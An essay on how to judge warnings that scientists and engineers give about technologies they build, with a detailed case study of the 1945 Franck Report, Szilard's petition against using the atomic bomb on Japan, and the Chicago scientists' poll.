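# Scientists and engineers who warned about technologies they were building

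## What counts as a builder's warning and how it can be judged

Since the 1940s, people who make powerful technologies have repeatedly warned that those technologies could do grave harm. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project gave such warnings in 1945, before the bomb was used on any city, and many of them campaigned after the war for control of atomic energy. From 1949, several scientists who designed or advised on the hydrogen bomb warned about it too. In the 1970s, molecular biologists asked their own field to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms). Engineers at aerospace companies told their managers that a cargo door or a rocket seal could fail and kill people. In 2024, a group of biologists, some of whom had been working towards mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of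 those in natural life), argued that nobody should make them. Since 2023, researchers and executives at the companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have said publicly that such systems might one day cause human extinction.

Builders' warnings are hard to judge. Builders know the technology better than almost anyone, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also have careers in it, usually an employer, and sometimes a fortune at stake, and they often keep working on it after giving the warning. Critics have treated each of these facts as grounds for discounting what they say.

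### The definition and its edges

A builder is a scientist, engineer or executive whose work makes a technology possible. A builder's warning is a statement by a builder, to superiors or to the public, that the technology may do grave harm.

Most philosophical writing on this kind of speech is about whistleblowing, which only partly overlaps with builders' warnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists five elements that a case of whistleblowing usually has: an insider, information that is not public, illegal or immoral activity, a route around the normal chain of command, and an intention to solve the problem. Its example is Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, who told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving people about its product. A builder's warning also comes from a current or former insider, usually with the same intention,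 but the other three elements can be missing. A physicist can base a warning on published physics. The problem may be a project that breaks no law and is going as planned. An engineer who writes to the vice-president is still using the chain of command.

The physicist Leo Szilard is an awkward case because he pressed for an American atomic bomb project in 1939, then petitioned for restraint in using the bomb in 1945. He counts as a builder, and having asked for the bomb does not disqualify his warning about it, though it does open him to a charge of inconsistency.

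Rachel Carson, the marine biologist whose *Silent Spring* (1962) set off the American argument over pesticides, does not count as a builder because she studied and wrote about pesticides but did not make them. Outside critics like her may be right as often as builders, or more often, but they get a different reception. Defenders of the chemical companies questioned Carson's credentials, but they could not call her a traitor to an industry she had never worked in or ask why she kept making pesticides.

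A builder's warning can come from someone who has left the organization where they worked on the technology. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google by the time he began to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he still counts as a builder because his research on neural networks underlies today's chatbots. The philosopher Michael Davis's account of whistleblowing is narrower, since it counts only current insiders as whistleblowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people find this odd because it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed the National Security Agency.

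A scientist can give a builder's warning even if her company keeps it secret. Suppose a chemist discovers that her firm's solvent causes cancer. Recording this in a laboratory notebook without telling anyone is not a warning. If she tells the head of research, who locks her memo in a safe, she has given a builder's warning, even if the public learns of it thirty years later or never. Superiors count as an audience because, once she has told them, they are accountable for what they decide to do.

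### Danger, sincerity and whether to go on building

Arguments about a builder's warning tend to confuse whether the danger is real, whether the warner is sincere, and whether the warner should go on building. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, an engineer designing a dam might tell a newspaper that it will fail in a large flood. She may be sincere but have misread the rock. She may have read the rock correctly but gone to the newspaper because a rival firm has offered her a job. Or she may be both right and sincere, and still do better to stay on the project, because the owner will finish the dam with or without her and no one else on site will insist on a bigger spillway.

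Builders of the same technology can also disagree about it. *Apocalypse vs acceleration* (Financial Express, 2026) compared statements about the risk by several leading figures in AI. Hinton thought it not unreasonable to put the chance of AI killing humanity above 10 per cent. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI systems run on, saw "zero chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. The two statements cover different periods, but the men plainly disagree, and they may both be sincere. Trusting people because they are builders therefore gives a listener no way to choose between them.

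Whether a builder should keep building depends partly on what would happen to the danger if she left, and partly on whether she is willing to contribute to it. Philosophers of whistleblowing divide along similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard De George argues for speaking out because it can prevent harm to society. The duty to speak therefore depends on the chance of success and on how much the speaker would suffer, and nobody has to accept ruin for a disclosure that will change nothing. Davis bases the duty on complicity. He argues that an employee must speak when her own work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong, more to avoid taking part in the wrong than to stop it. De George's reasoning may give a builder good grounds to stay and argue, while Davis's would rule out staying and keeping quiet, though speaking up might be enough to clear her.

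### Four standard objections

Four objections to builders' warnings recur. The competence, interest and consistency objections are ad hominem arguments, which use an attack on a speaker as a reason against what the speaker has said. The fourth, the loyalty objection, is a complaint about the act of speaking. Hitchcock writes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that textbooks typically treat all ad hominem arguments as fallacies, on the ground that facts about the speaker are irrelevant to the merits of the claim.

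Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, gives a more useful rule. An audience that relies on a speaker's word has to judge whether the speaker is competent, sincere and fair. Evidence against any of these is a good reason to be less confident in the claim, but not to think it false. Once the speaker offers an argument that others can examine, the speaker's character has no bearing on whether that argument is valid.

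Aikin adds, however, that new facts can overturn most practical arguments, so the audience still depends on the speaker to have looked for those facts and not to have hidden them. This matters a great deal for builders, who often work under military secrecy or commercial confidentiality. Their listeners may follow the reasoning without being able to see the data, and then they rely on the builder's word more than they may realise. Aikin nonetheless advises people to use arguments against the speaker sparingly, because they tend to find them relevant against opponents and irrelevant against their own side.

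The competence objection is that builders know the technique but that this gives them no authority on policy. It assumes that the warning depends on judgements about governments, markets or human behaviour, and that skill in physics or programming is no training for those judgements. Both assumptions are often true. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) attacks the idea that the people who make AI must know best, and in it the linguist Emily Bender calls for many different kinds of expertise. The essay also contains a fair example of a builder speaking outside his field. Hinton suspects that today's AI has some form of awareness, and very few cognitive scientists agree. The simplest reply to the objection is to judge the two parts of a warning separately. Builders have expertise in what the device can do, but their proposals for what a government ought to do about it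 should be judged on the reasons given, like anyone else's. The same applies when a builder says that all will be well, because that is also a judgement about society.

The interest objection assumes that the warner stands to gain money, power or autonomy if people believe the warning, and that people in that position will give such warnings whether or not they are true. Aikin gives the simplest reply, which is that a conflict of interest does not make a claim false but is a reason to look for corroboration from someone else.

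Versions of this objection differ in how much they prove. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI companies need investors and customers to think their technology is immensely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He thinks the warnings help sell the product, "intentional or not", but allows that the risk may still be real, so his argument doesn't show that the warnings are false or insincere.

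Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers a stronger version, in which companies talk up the danger to raise their share prices, distract from present harms or win rules that shut out smaller rivals. He looks for people who share the fear without the motive, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. He also checks what people said before they had the motive. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was discussing the risk in 2013, before the company existed. These are the right checks, and they provide strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the fear. They are much weaker evidence against Serazio, because a belief someone has held since 2013 can still help sell software in 2026. Academic AI researchers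 also have some stake in the fear, because their field gains standing when people think it is important.

If people give up something of value to issue a warning, such as a job, research or income, that is further evidence against a selfish motive. It is evidence only that they are sincere, because people have also made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

The loyalty objection is that a warner owes loyalty to a country, an employer or colleagues, and betrays it by speaking out. Someone can raise this objection and still accept that the danger is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty gives the employer's argument that staff should take their grievances to people inside, and that a public disclosure can cripple an organisation and hurt many in it who did nothing wrong. Some writers reject the duty of loyalty because they see a job as an exchange of labour for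 money. The simplest reply accepts the duty but sets limits to it. A loyal member can oppose what the group is doing, and a group can forfeit loyalty by how it behaves. The entry's conditions for going outside the organisation include that disclosure is a last resort, that the wrong is serious, that the evidence would stand up in public and that speaking has some prospect of working. In principle, the objection should not arise when a builder warns only superiors, because the warning stays inside the organisation.

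Philosophers disagree about whether the warner's motive matters. *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017) makes proper intent a condition of a justified disclosure. The encyclopedia's entry on loyalty leaves room for the view that motive affects how much praise the speaker deserves, not whether speaking out was right. That seems the better view for warnings of grave harm, because a town below a weak dam needs the news whatever the engineer's reasons for giving it. A bad motive can still lead people to ignore the warning by making the speaker less credible.

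Loyalty also affects how many warnings there are to judge. In a review of the psychology of whistleblowing, Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe a trade-off in which people are more likely to speak the more they value fairness, and less likely the more they value loyalty. If that is right, a close-knit project should produce fewer public warnings than a loose one, however dangerous the work.

Builders who warn about a technology but keep working on it face the consistency objection, which holds that anyone who believed the warning would stop, so a builder who continues must not believe it. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect how dangerous the technology is. The assumption that a believer would stop is also weak, because a builder may believe both that the technology is dangerous and that others will build it anyway, with less care. Hinton gave a simpler version of this reasoning in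 a news report that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He called it "the normal excuse", and he was right to be wary of it, since anyone who simply likes the work or the salary can say the same thing.

The consistency objection influences audiences, even if it is weak. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) describe two large online surveys about a climate researcher who advises people to fly less and save energy at home. They varied the researcher's described carbon footprint, which affected both the researcher's credibility and the impact of the advice, even though flying less saves the same amount of fuel whoever recommends it.

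### Contemporary and later verdicts

A contemporary verdict is the judgement of the people who received a warning at the time. A later verdict is the judgement that historians, officials or the warners themselves reach once they know the outcome. Later judges have more information, but knowing the outcome also distorts their judgement, so their verdict is not necessarily correct.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described to undergraduates other people's decisions under uncertainty, about medical matters or money gambles, and their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023)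 repeated it with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

A single outcome is often weak evidence for or against a warning. Suppose a builder puts the chance of disaster at one in ten, a critic puts it at zero, and an onlooker thinks the two equally likely to be right. If no disaster follows, the onlooker's confidence in the builder should fall only from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47 per cent, because the builder gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the critic gave it a probability of 1. A disaster would refute the critic's estimate, but it would not show that the builder's proposed response was wise.

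Warnings also change what happens. If managers redesign the part, or scientists halt the experiments, and nothing goes wrong, the safe outcome doesn't show whether the precaution was needed. A disaster can also make a warner look right by accident, if it happens in a way the warner never mentioned. A warning should therefore be judged by what the warner and the audience had grounds to believe at the time. Later discoveries still count where they bear on the mechanism. An experiment that rules out the feared reaction, or a wreck in which investigators find that the named part failed as the engineer described, is much stronger evidence than whether people lived or died.

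### The questions for each case

The same questions apply to the Chicago physicists and to the AI companies:

- Who warned whom? A manager, a president and the readers of a newspaper have very different powers to act.
- What did the warner request? It might be a redesigned part, a treaty, or a moratorium, which is an agreed halt to specified work until stated conditions are met. Some warners request nothing definite, which leaves their audience with little to accept or refuse.
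- On what evidence? A test result that others can repeat deserves a different hearing from an analogy or a forecast.
- At what cost to the warner?
- With what result? This takes in the contemporary verdict, anything that people did because of the warning, and the later verdict where there is one.

These cases are useful because in each, builders put a danger on record while other people could still act on it, and enough evidence survives to show how those people replied. They are not a random sample of builders' warnings, so nobody can work out from them how often such warnings prove right.

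## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who organised the 1945 petition, began trying to keep nuclear physics out of dangerous hands before anyone knew how to build a nuclear bomb. In 1933, as a refugee in London, he realised that an element whose atoms gave off two neutrons for each one they absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, persuaded the British government to make the patent secret because it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought, correctly, that the mechanisms he was then considering would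 not work, and they found secrecy alien to science. They also suspected him of wanting the patent for the money. This was an early instance of the objection that a warning serves the warner's own interests, but a weak one, since inventors who want royalties do not usually ask a government to keep their patents secret.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in America, learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons. He wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi's response was "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that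 Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

Szilard's first attempt to organise secrecy failed within weeks. In March 1939, Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris reported that fission releases neutrons. In April the team refused to hold back further results, partly because a mistaken American press report had made it seem that the secret was already out. In its next paper, the team estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. According to Weart, this convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

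In 1940 the physicists agreed to withhold results, as Szilard had urged. He held back his own paper on how a reactor might work. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but agreed when his head of department asked. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. By the summer a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was vetting American papers on fission, with no government involvement. The moratorium covered publishing but not research, and it was the only time others working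 on the technology did what Szilard asked early enough to matter.

Szilard wanted secrecy, and wanted the United States to start work on a bomb, so that Germany would not get one first. In July 1939 he and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner, worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein to warn the Belgians. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, advised them to write to President Roosevelt instead. Szilard drafted the letter, Einstein signed it, and Sachs delivered it in October. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and the effort eventually grew into the Manhattan Project, the army's atomic bomb programme. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) lists Szilard as chief physicist from 1942 to 1946 at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked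 on reactors and plutonium.

The fear of a German bomb, which had been Szilard's reason for building one, began to abate in 1943, when the war turned against Germany. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that for many of the project's scientists, fear about the world after the war replaced it. In the spring of 1945, Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass it to the new president, Harry Truman. Germany surrendered in May.

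### Bohr and Rotblat in 1944

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had already appealed directly to heads of government, with far better access than the Chicago scientists would have in 1945. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he advised the bomb designers at Los Alamos. He did not ask for the work to stop, but he concluded that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready. He thought a later announcement would look like a threat and make any agreement on control much harder. He made this case to Winston Churchill in May 1944, at a meeting that went badly, and in August to Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic. In September the two leaders rejected the idea in a written note, which also called for an inquiry into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

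Histories usually describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. By his own account, written forty years later, he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort, and he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure warned no one at the time. He turned to medical physics. The consistency objection does not apply to Rotblat, because he gave up his place on the project when his reason for being there had gone.

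### The argument of the Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, told his staff about the decision. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), some of them then formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. Its seven members included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the report, which the committee finished on 11 June.

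*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) begins by addressing the objection that scientists were not qualified to advise on national and international policy. The scientists did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on these matters, but argued that they should be heard because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger. They felt a duty to ask the government to study it.

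The Franck Report then considered how the United States might protect itself without an international agreement. It argued that keeping American discoveries secret would work for a few years at most. The fundamental facts were common knowledge, and British scientists knew as much as Americans about the basic wartime progress. Soviet physicists had understood the implications by 1940 and had the experience to retrace the American work. After the war, the project's staff would scatter to universities and keep studying related problems.

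The Franck Report also argued that an attempt to monopolize uranium would fail. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium on its own land. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, and the committee thought American security should not depend on the slim chance that it had no large uranium reserves.

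The committee argued that having more and better bombs than any other country would not prevent a sudden attack on the United States. An enemy that feared being outgunned might strike first by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them off together. Retaliation would be difficult if that enemy's people and factories were spread over a large territory. The only other protection the committee could see was to disperse American cities and industries until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. It admitted that the difficulties were "staggering", and it raised the idea to show what the country would face without an agreement.

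The argument about the arsenal has held up least well of the three. The Franck Report gave little weight to the possibility that two countries with large arsenals might deter each other for decades. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is only weak evidence against the report's view, because the report described a temptation to attack and did not predict an attack by a certain date.

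The committee then made its argument about Japan twice, from opposite assumptions. It first assumed that an agreement was possible. A surprise attack might ruin the chances of one, because other countries would hardly trust a nation that had secretly prepared such an indiscriminate weapon, suddenly released it, and then proposed to abolish it. The committee added that the American public would probably disapprove. Polls had found most Americans against using poison gas on Japan even if it would shorten the war.

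The Franck Report then assumed that effective control was unlikely. An unlimited arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration that the weapon existed, so the United States should delay that demonstration for as long as it could. The report said the bomb programme was about to enter a second stage, in which it would turn common isotopes of uranium and thorium into bomb material, and that this could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Without a demonstration, other countries would enter the race only reluctantly and on guesswork. Even a harmless demonstration would therefore be a mistake, unless the government needed one to win support for further development. The report's optimistic and pessimistic assumptions led to opposite advice about a demonstration, but a surprise attack on Japan was unwise under both.

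This is a good way to argue with officials because it does not require them to share the scientists' hopes. Its weakness is the assumption that little would be lost by waiting. The committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary bombing would already have reduced the largest cities to ashes, so it considered the military gain modest. Anyone who expected the bomb to end the war within days and prevent the deaths an invasion would cause would weigh a far larger benefit against the same risks.

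The Franck committee favored having the United States demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offer to renounce it if other nations agreed to joint supervision. The United States could still use the bomb on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a named region. The committee offered only preliminary ideas for international control, such as rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined.

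The committee also expected people to wonder why the scientists who had started the project were reluctant to try out the bomb. It replied that they had worked so fast because they feared that Germany could build one and would have no scruples about using it. This fairly answers the charge of inconsistency, because a bomb built to answer a German one need not be used against Japan. It doesn't explain why anyone should go on making bombs after Germany's defeat, and the committee never asked anyone to stop. The pessimistic half of its argument does explain this, because the committee wanted the United States to have a long lead if there was going to be a race.

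The Franck Report estimated that other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The forecast was very nearly right about the timing, but only partly right about how the Soviet Union would build a bomb. The committee had reasoned from what Soviet physicists could work out for themselves, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed them the design of the plutonium bomb, which they copied.

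The committee predicted the power of the bombs less accurately. It thought that in ten years a bomb might have the effect of 20,000 tons of TNT. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, gives the yield of the Nagasaki bomb as about 21,000 tons, and the Air Force dropped it less than nine weeks after the committee finished its report. The Chicago laboratory had worked on making the explosive material, while Los Alamos had designed the bombs, so people building a technology can lack expertise in other parts of the same project.

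### The reply from Washington

Franck carried the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. In a covering note, Compton urged Stimson to study the report but complained that Franck's committee had not considered the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He also objected that without wartime use the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Rabinowitch later remembered the feeling of living behind "a kind of soundproof wall". The museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. But Burr's collection includes a memorandum of 26 June in which Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarised the report's basic arguments for him. Stimson was therefore probably sent this summary, five days after the committee that advised him had reached its decision.

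The substantive answer to the Franck Report came from other scientists building the bomb, the four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel: Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 16 June, the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. The panel reported that their colleagues disagreed about how to use it, and sided with those who favoured immediate military use: "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

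In the disclaimer, builders raise the competence objection against themselves, and it weakens the panel's advice as much as Franck's. Physicists had no special knowledge of Japanese politics, which they would have needed to judge whether a demonstration would move the government in Tokyo to surrender. The panel also judged a demonstration mainly by whether it would end the war, while Franck's committee wanted one chiefly to make a later agreement possible. The panel addressed that aim in only one sentence, which reported that some colleagues believed military use would improve international prospects.

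On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb as soon as possible, against a target that combined war industry with a city. It did accept one of the scientists' suggestions and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the Potsdam conference in July. There, Truman said only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The Panel may have been less useful for its advice than for managing the laboratories. Its members had permission to tell their staff that they had enjoyed "complete freedom to present their views". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Groves as saying that officials had not set up the Interim Committee mainly to get its advice.

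When Rabinowitch asked in January 1946 for permission to publish the Franck Report, the Manhattan Project's censors required eight changes. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes them. Some were technical, such as removing references to thorium and changing "million" to "thousand" in a comparison that hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Others were plainly political. The censors cut the sentence arguing that a surprise attack might destroy the chance of an agreement, and they softened a complaint about leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone". They inked over one line so thoroughly that Wellerstein could read it only from an original copy in the National Archives. It expressed the scientists' fear that an unannounced attack might lead other nations "to regard us as a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is unsure of the word "nascent". Gene Dannen,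 who transcribed the report's original text, attributes the ink to officials' outrage at the report. Wellerstein attributes it to the censors' review, which is better documented because he found the list of changes in a letter of February 1946. The two explanations are compatible, because removing the line served no security purpose.

### The petition and where it stopped

Szilard next appealed to the president, shifting his argument from expediency to morality. In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, he asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). He called the bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities", and wrote that American aircraft were already attacking Japanese cities with methods that Americans had condemned when Germans used them against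 England. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed this version.

Szilard rewrote the petition to widen support. The version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), left out the passages about ruthlessness and replaced the call for a ban with a condition. It said the United States should not use the bomb unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them. It asked that Truman then decide in the light of his moral responsibilities. Seventy people signed, including Szilard, eleven more than had signed the earlier version.

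Szilard did not expect his petition to succeed. In a letter of 4 July to colleagues at other sites, he argued that scientists should go on record however small their chance of influencing events (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*). He wrote that many of them blamed individual Germans for failing to protest against their government's crimes. Protesting would have put those Germans' lives at risk, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

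Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, where many people were willing to sign before the army stopped it from circulating. Officers argued that it endangered security by implying that the bomb was nearly ready. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, examined the surviving sheets in the National Archives for *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* and found at least 67 Oak Ridge names. These people had signed a different text, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon to Japan before using it without restriction. Including the Chicago signatures and 18 on another version dated 13 July, he counted about 152 in all. Published counts vary widely because historians have counted different sheets.

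Szilard had hoped that Edward Teller would collect signatures at Los Alamos, where the bomb designers worked, but Teller declined. He later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure, and that he was ashamed of having listened. *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945) does not mention Oppenheimer. In it, Teller wrote that Szilard's objections had not convinced him and that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing", since it would convince people that the next war would be fatal. He also argued that the accident of having made the weapon gave scientists no right to a voice in its use. If Szilard ever did persuade him, he wrote, he would stop work but would hardly start protesting, a rare example of a builder applying the consistency objection to himself. Oppenheimer may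 well have given him some of these reasons, but the letter is better evidence than the later interview of what Teller was willing to say he believed that July.

Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to Truman and asked that it be opened only by someone authorised to open the president's mail. His colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he gave the sheets to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August. Truman was still in Europe, and Harrison put the petition in the secret file.

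An official memorandum of May 1946 gives three reasons for not sending the petition to Truman: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. Gest blames Groves above all. Nichols, though, had recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", partly because he hoped to keep the scientists to official channels. After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer told Szilard that publication might lead readers to conclude that there had been dissension in the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958.

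### What happened to Szilard and the signers

On the day Szilard wrote to his colleagues about the small risk they ran, Groves was looking for evidence against him. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* contains the 1945 letters between Groves and Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, about a meeting Lindemann had with Szilard in 1943. If Szilard had given away secrets then, Groves could have had him charged under the Espionage Act. Lindemann was no ally of Szilard's, and wrote that Szilard had "a bee in his bonnet" about the international consequences of nuclear physics. But he remembered that Szilard's security was good "to the point of brusqueness", because Szilard had refused to discuss technical matters with him. Groves never found grounds for a charge. Szilard chose to give up physics and became a professor of biophysics at Chicago.

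Accounts of the other signers conflict. According to the museum's account of Szilard's campaign, few of them could continue in the weapons industry; many could not get security clearance, and others objected to the work. Dannen points to two later lists in the government's files, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, in which officials sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. He infers that the purpose was retaliation. The lists suggest that someone was watching the signers, but the departure dates are weak evidence of retaliation, because wartime laboratories shed many staff once the war ended. Neither Dannen nor the museum names a signer who lost a job for signing.

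The later careers of the best-known signers are also evidence against a general purge. Wigner directed research at Oak Ridge in 1946 and 1947 and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report but not the petition, became the Commission's chairman. Gest received a certificate from Stimson thanking him for helping to build the bomb. Junior signers had less protection, and some may have lost work in ways that left no record. It seems that the petition was risky for its signers and that the one documented attempt to punish one of them, Szilard, failed. The signers could not have known in July 1945 how things would turn out, so their signatures are still some evidence that they were sincere.

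### The Chicago poll

When Nichols forwarded the petition, he told Groves that the papers as a whole supported the plan to use the bomb. His evidence was a poll of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, which the chemist Farrington Daniels had organised at Compton's request. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes on five courses of action, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled.

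| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
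| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two options and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Adding options 2, 3 and 4 gives 83 per cent in favour of some kind of demonstration. In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* counted only options 2 and 3, which gives 72 per cent for a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender.

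They differ because 69 people chose option 2 and nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan". The phrase could mean bombing a Japanese base and killing the people there, or exploding a bomb over empty ground or water where the Japanese could see it. The words "before full use" imply something less than an attack on a city, but they do not rule out deaths. Voters could have chosen the option with quite different things in mind.

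Still, the poll shows that most of the laboratory did not hold the position of Szilard's first draft, since only 19 people, or 13 per cent, chose an option that ruled out military use in that war. Only the 23 who chose option 1 clearly left room for the plan the Interim Committee had adopted, which included no demonstration or warning. Nichols could claim majority support for that plan only by assuming that everyone who chose option 2 wanted an attack.

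The published transcription of Daniels's report dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Histories usually give 12 July, which was a Thursday, so the "18" is probably a misreading of "12". If the vote was on 12 July, the scientists voted on what to do with the atomic bomb four days before it was first tested, in New Mexico on 16 July.

### Whether a demonstration or the warning could have changed events

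The case against a demonstration was partly practical. Stimson argued in 1947 that a dud would have been worse than no demonstration, and that the country had no bombs to waste. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered the idea but concluded it would not be enough after such a terrible war. Events in August give this view some support. Japan's leaders did not surrender in the two days after Hiroshima, and they were still divided on 9 August, after the Soviet Union had declared war and a second bomb had fallen on Nagasaki, so the emperor had to decide. It is hard to see how an explosion on a barren island would have brought surrender on its own when the destruction of Hiroshima had not done so at once.

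A demonstration combined with better terms is a more serious possibility, and the historians in Burr's collection disagree about it. Gar Alperovitz argues that a promise to keep the emperor, together with Soviet entry into the war, would have brought surrender without the bomb, and that American officials knew it. Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even if Truman had clarified the emperor's position. Richard Frank points to a July 1945 American intelligence estimate that the Japanese army would want terms allowing its eventual revival, which no Allied government could have accepted. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa stresses that the Japanese government could not agree on any concrete proposal. On this evidence, Alperovitz's view looks less likely, at least for the first week or two of August. A few more weeks of blockade and Soviet attack might have changed that, though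 people would have kept dying while the Americans waited.

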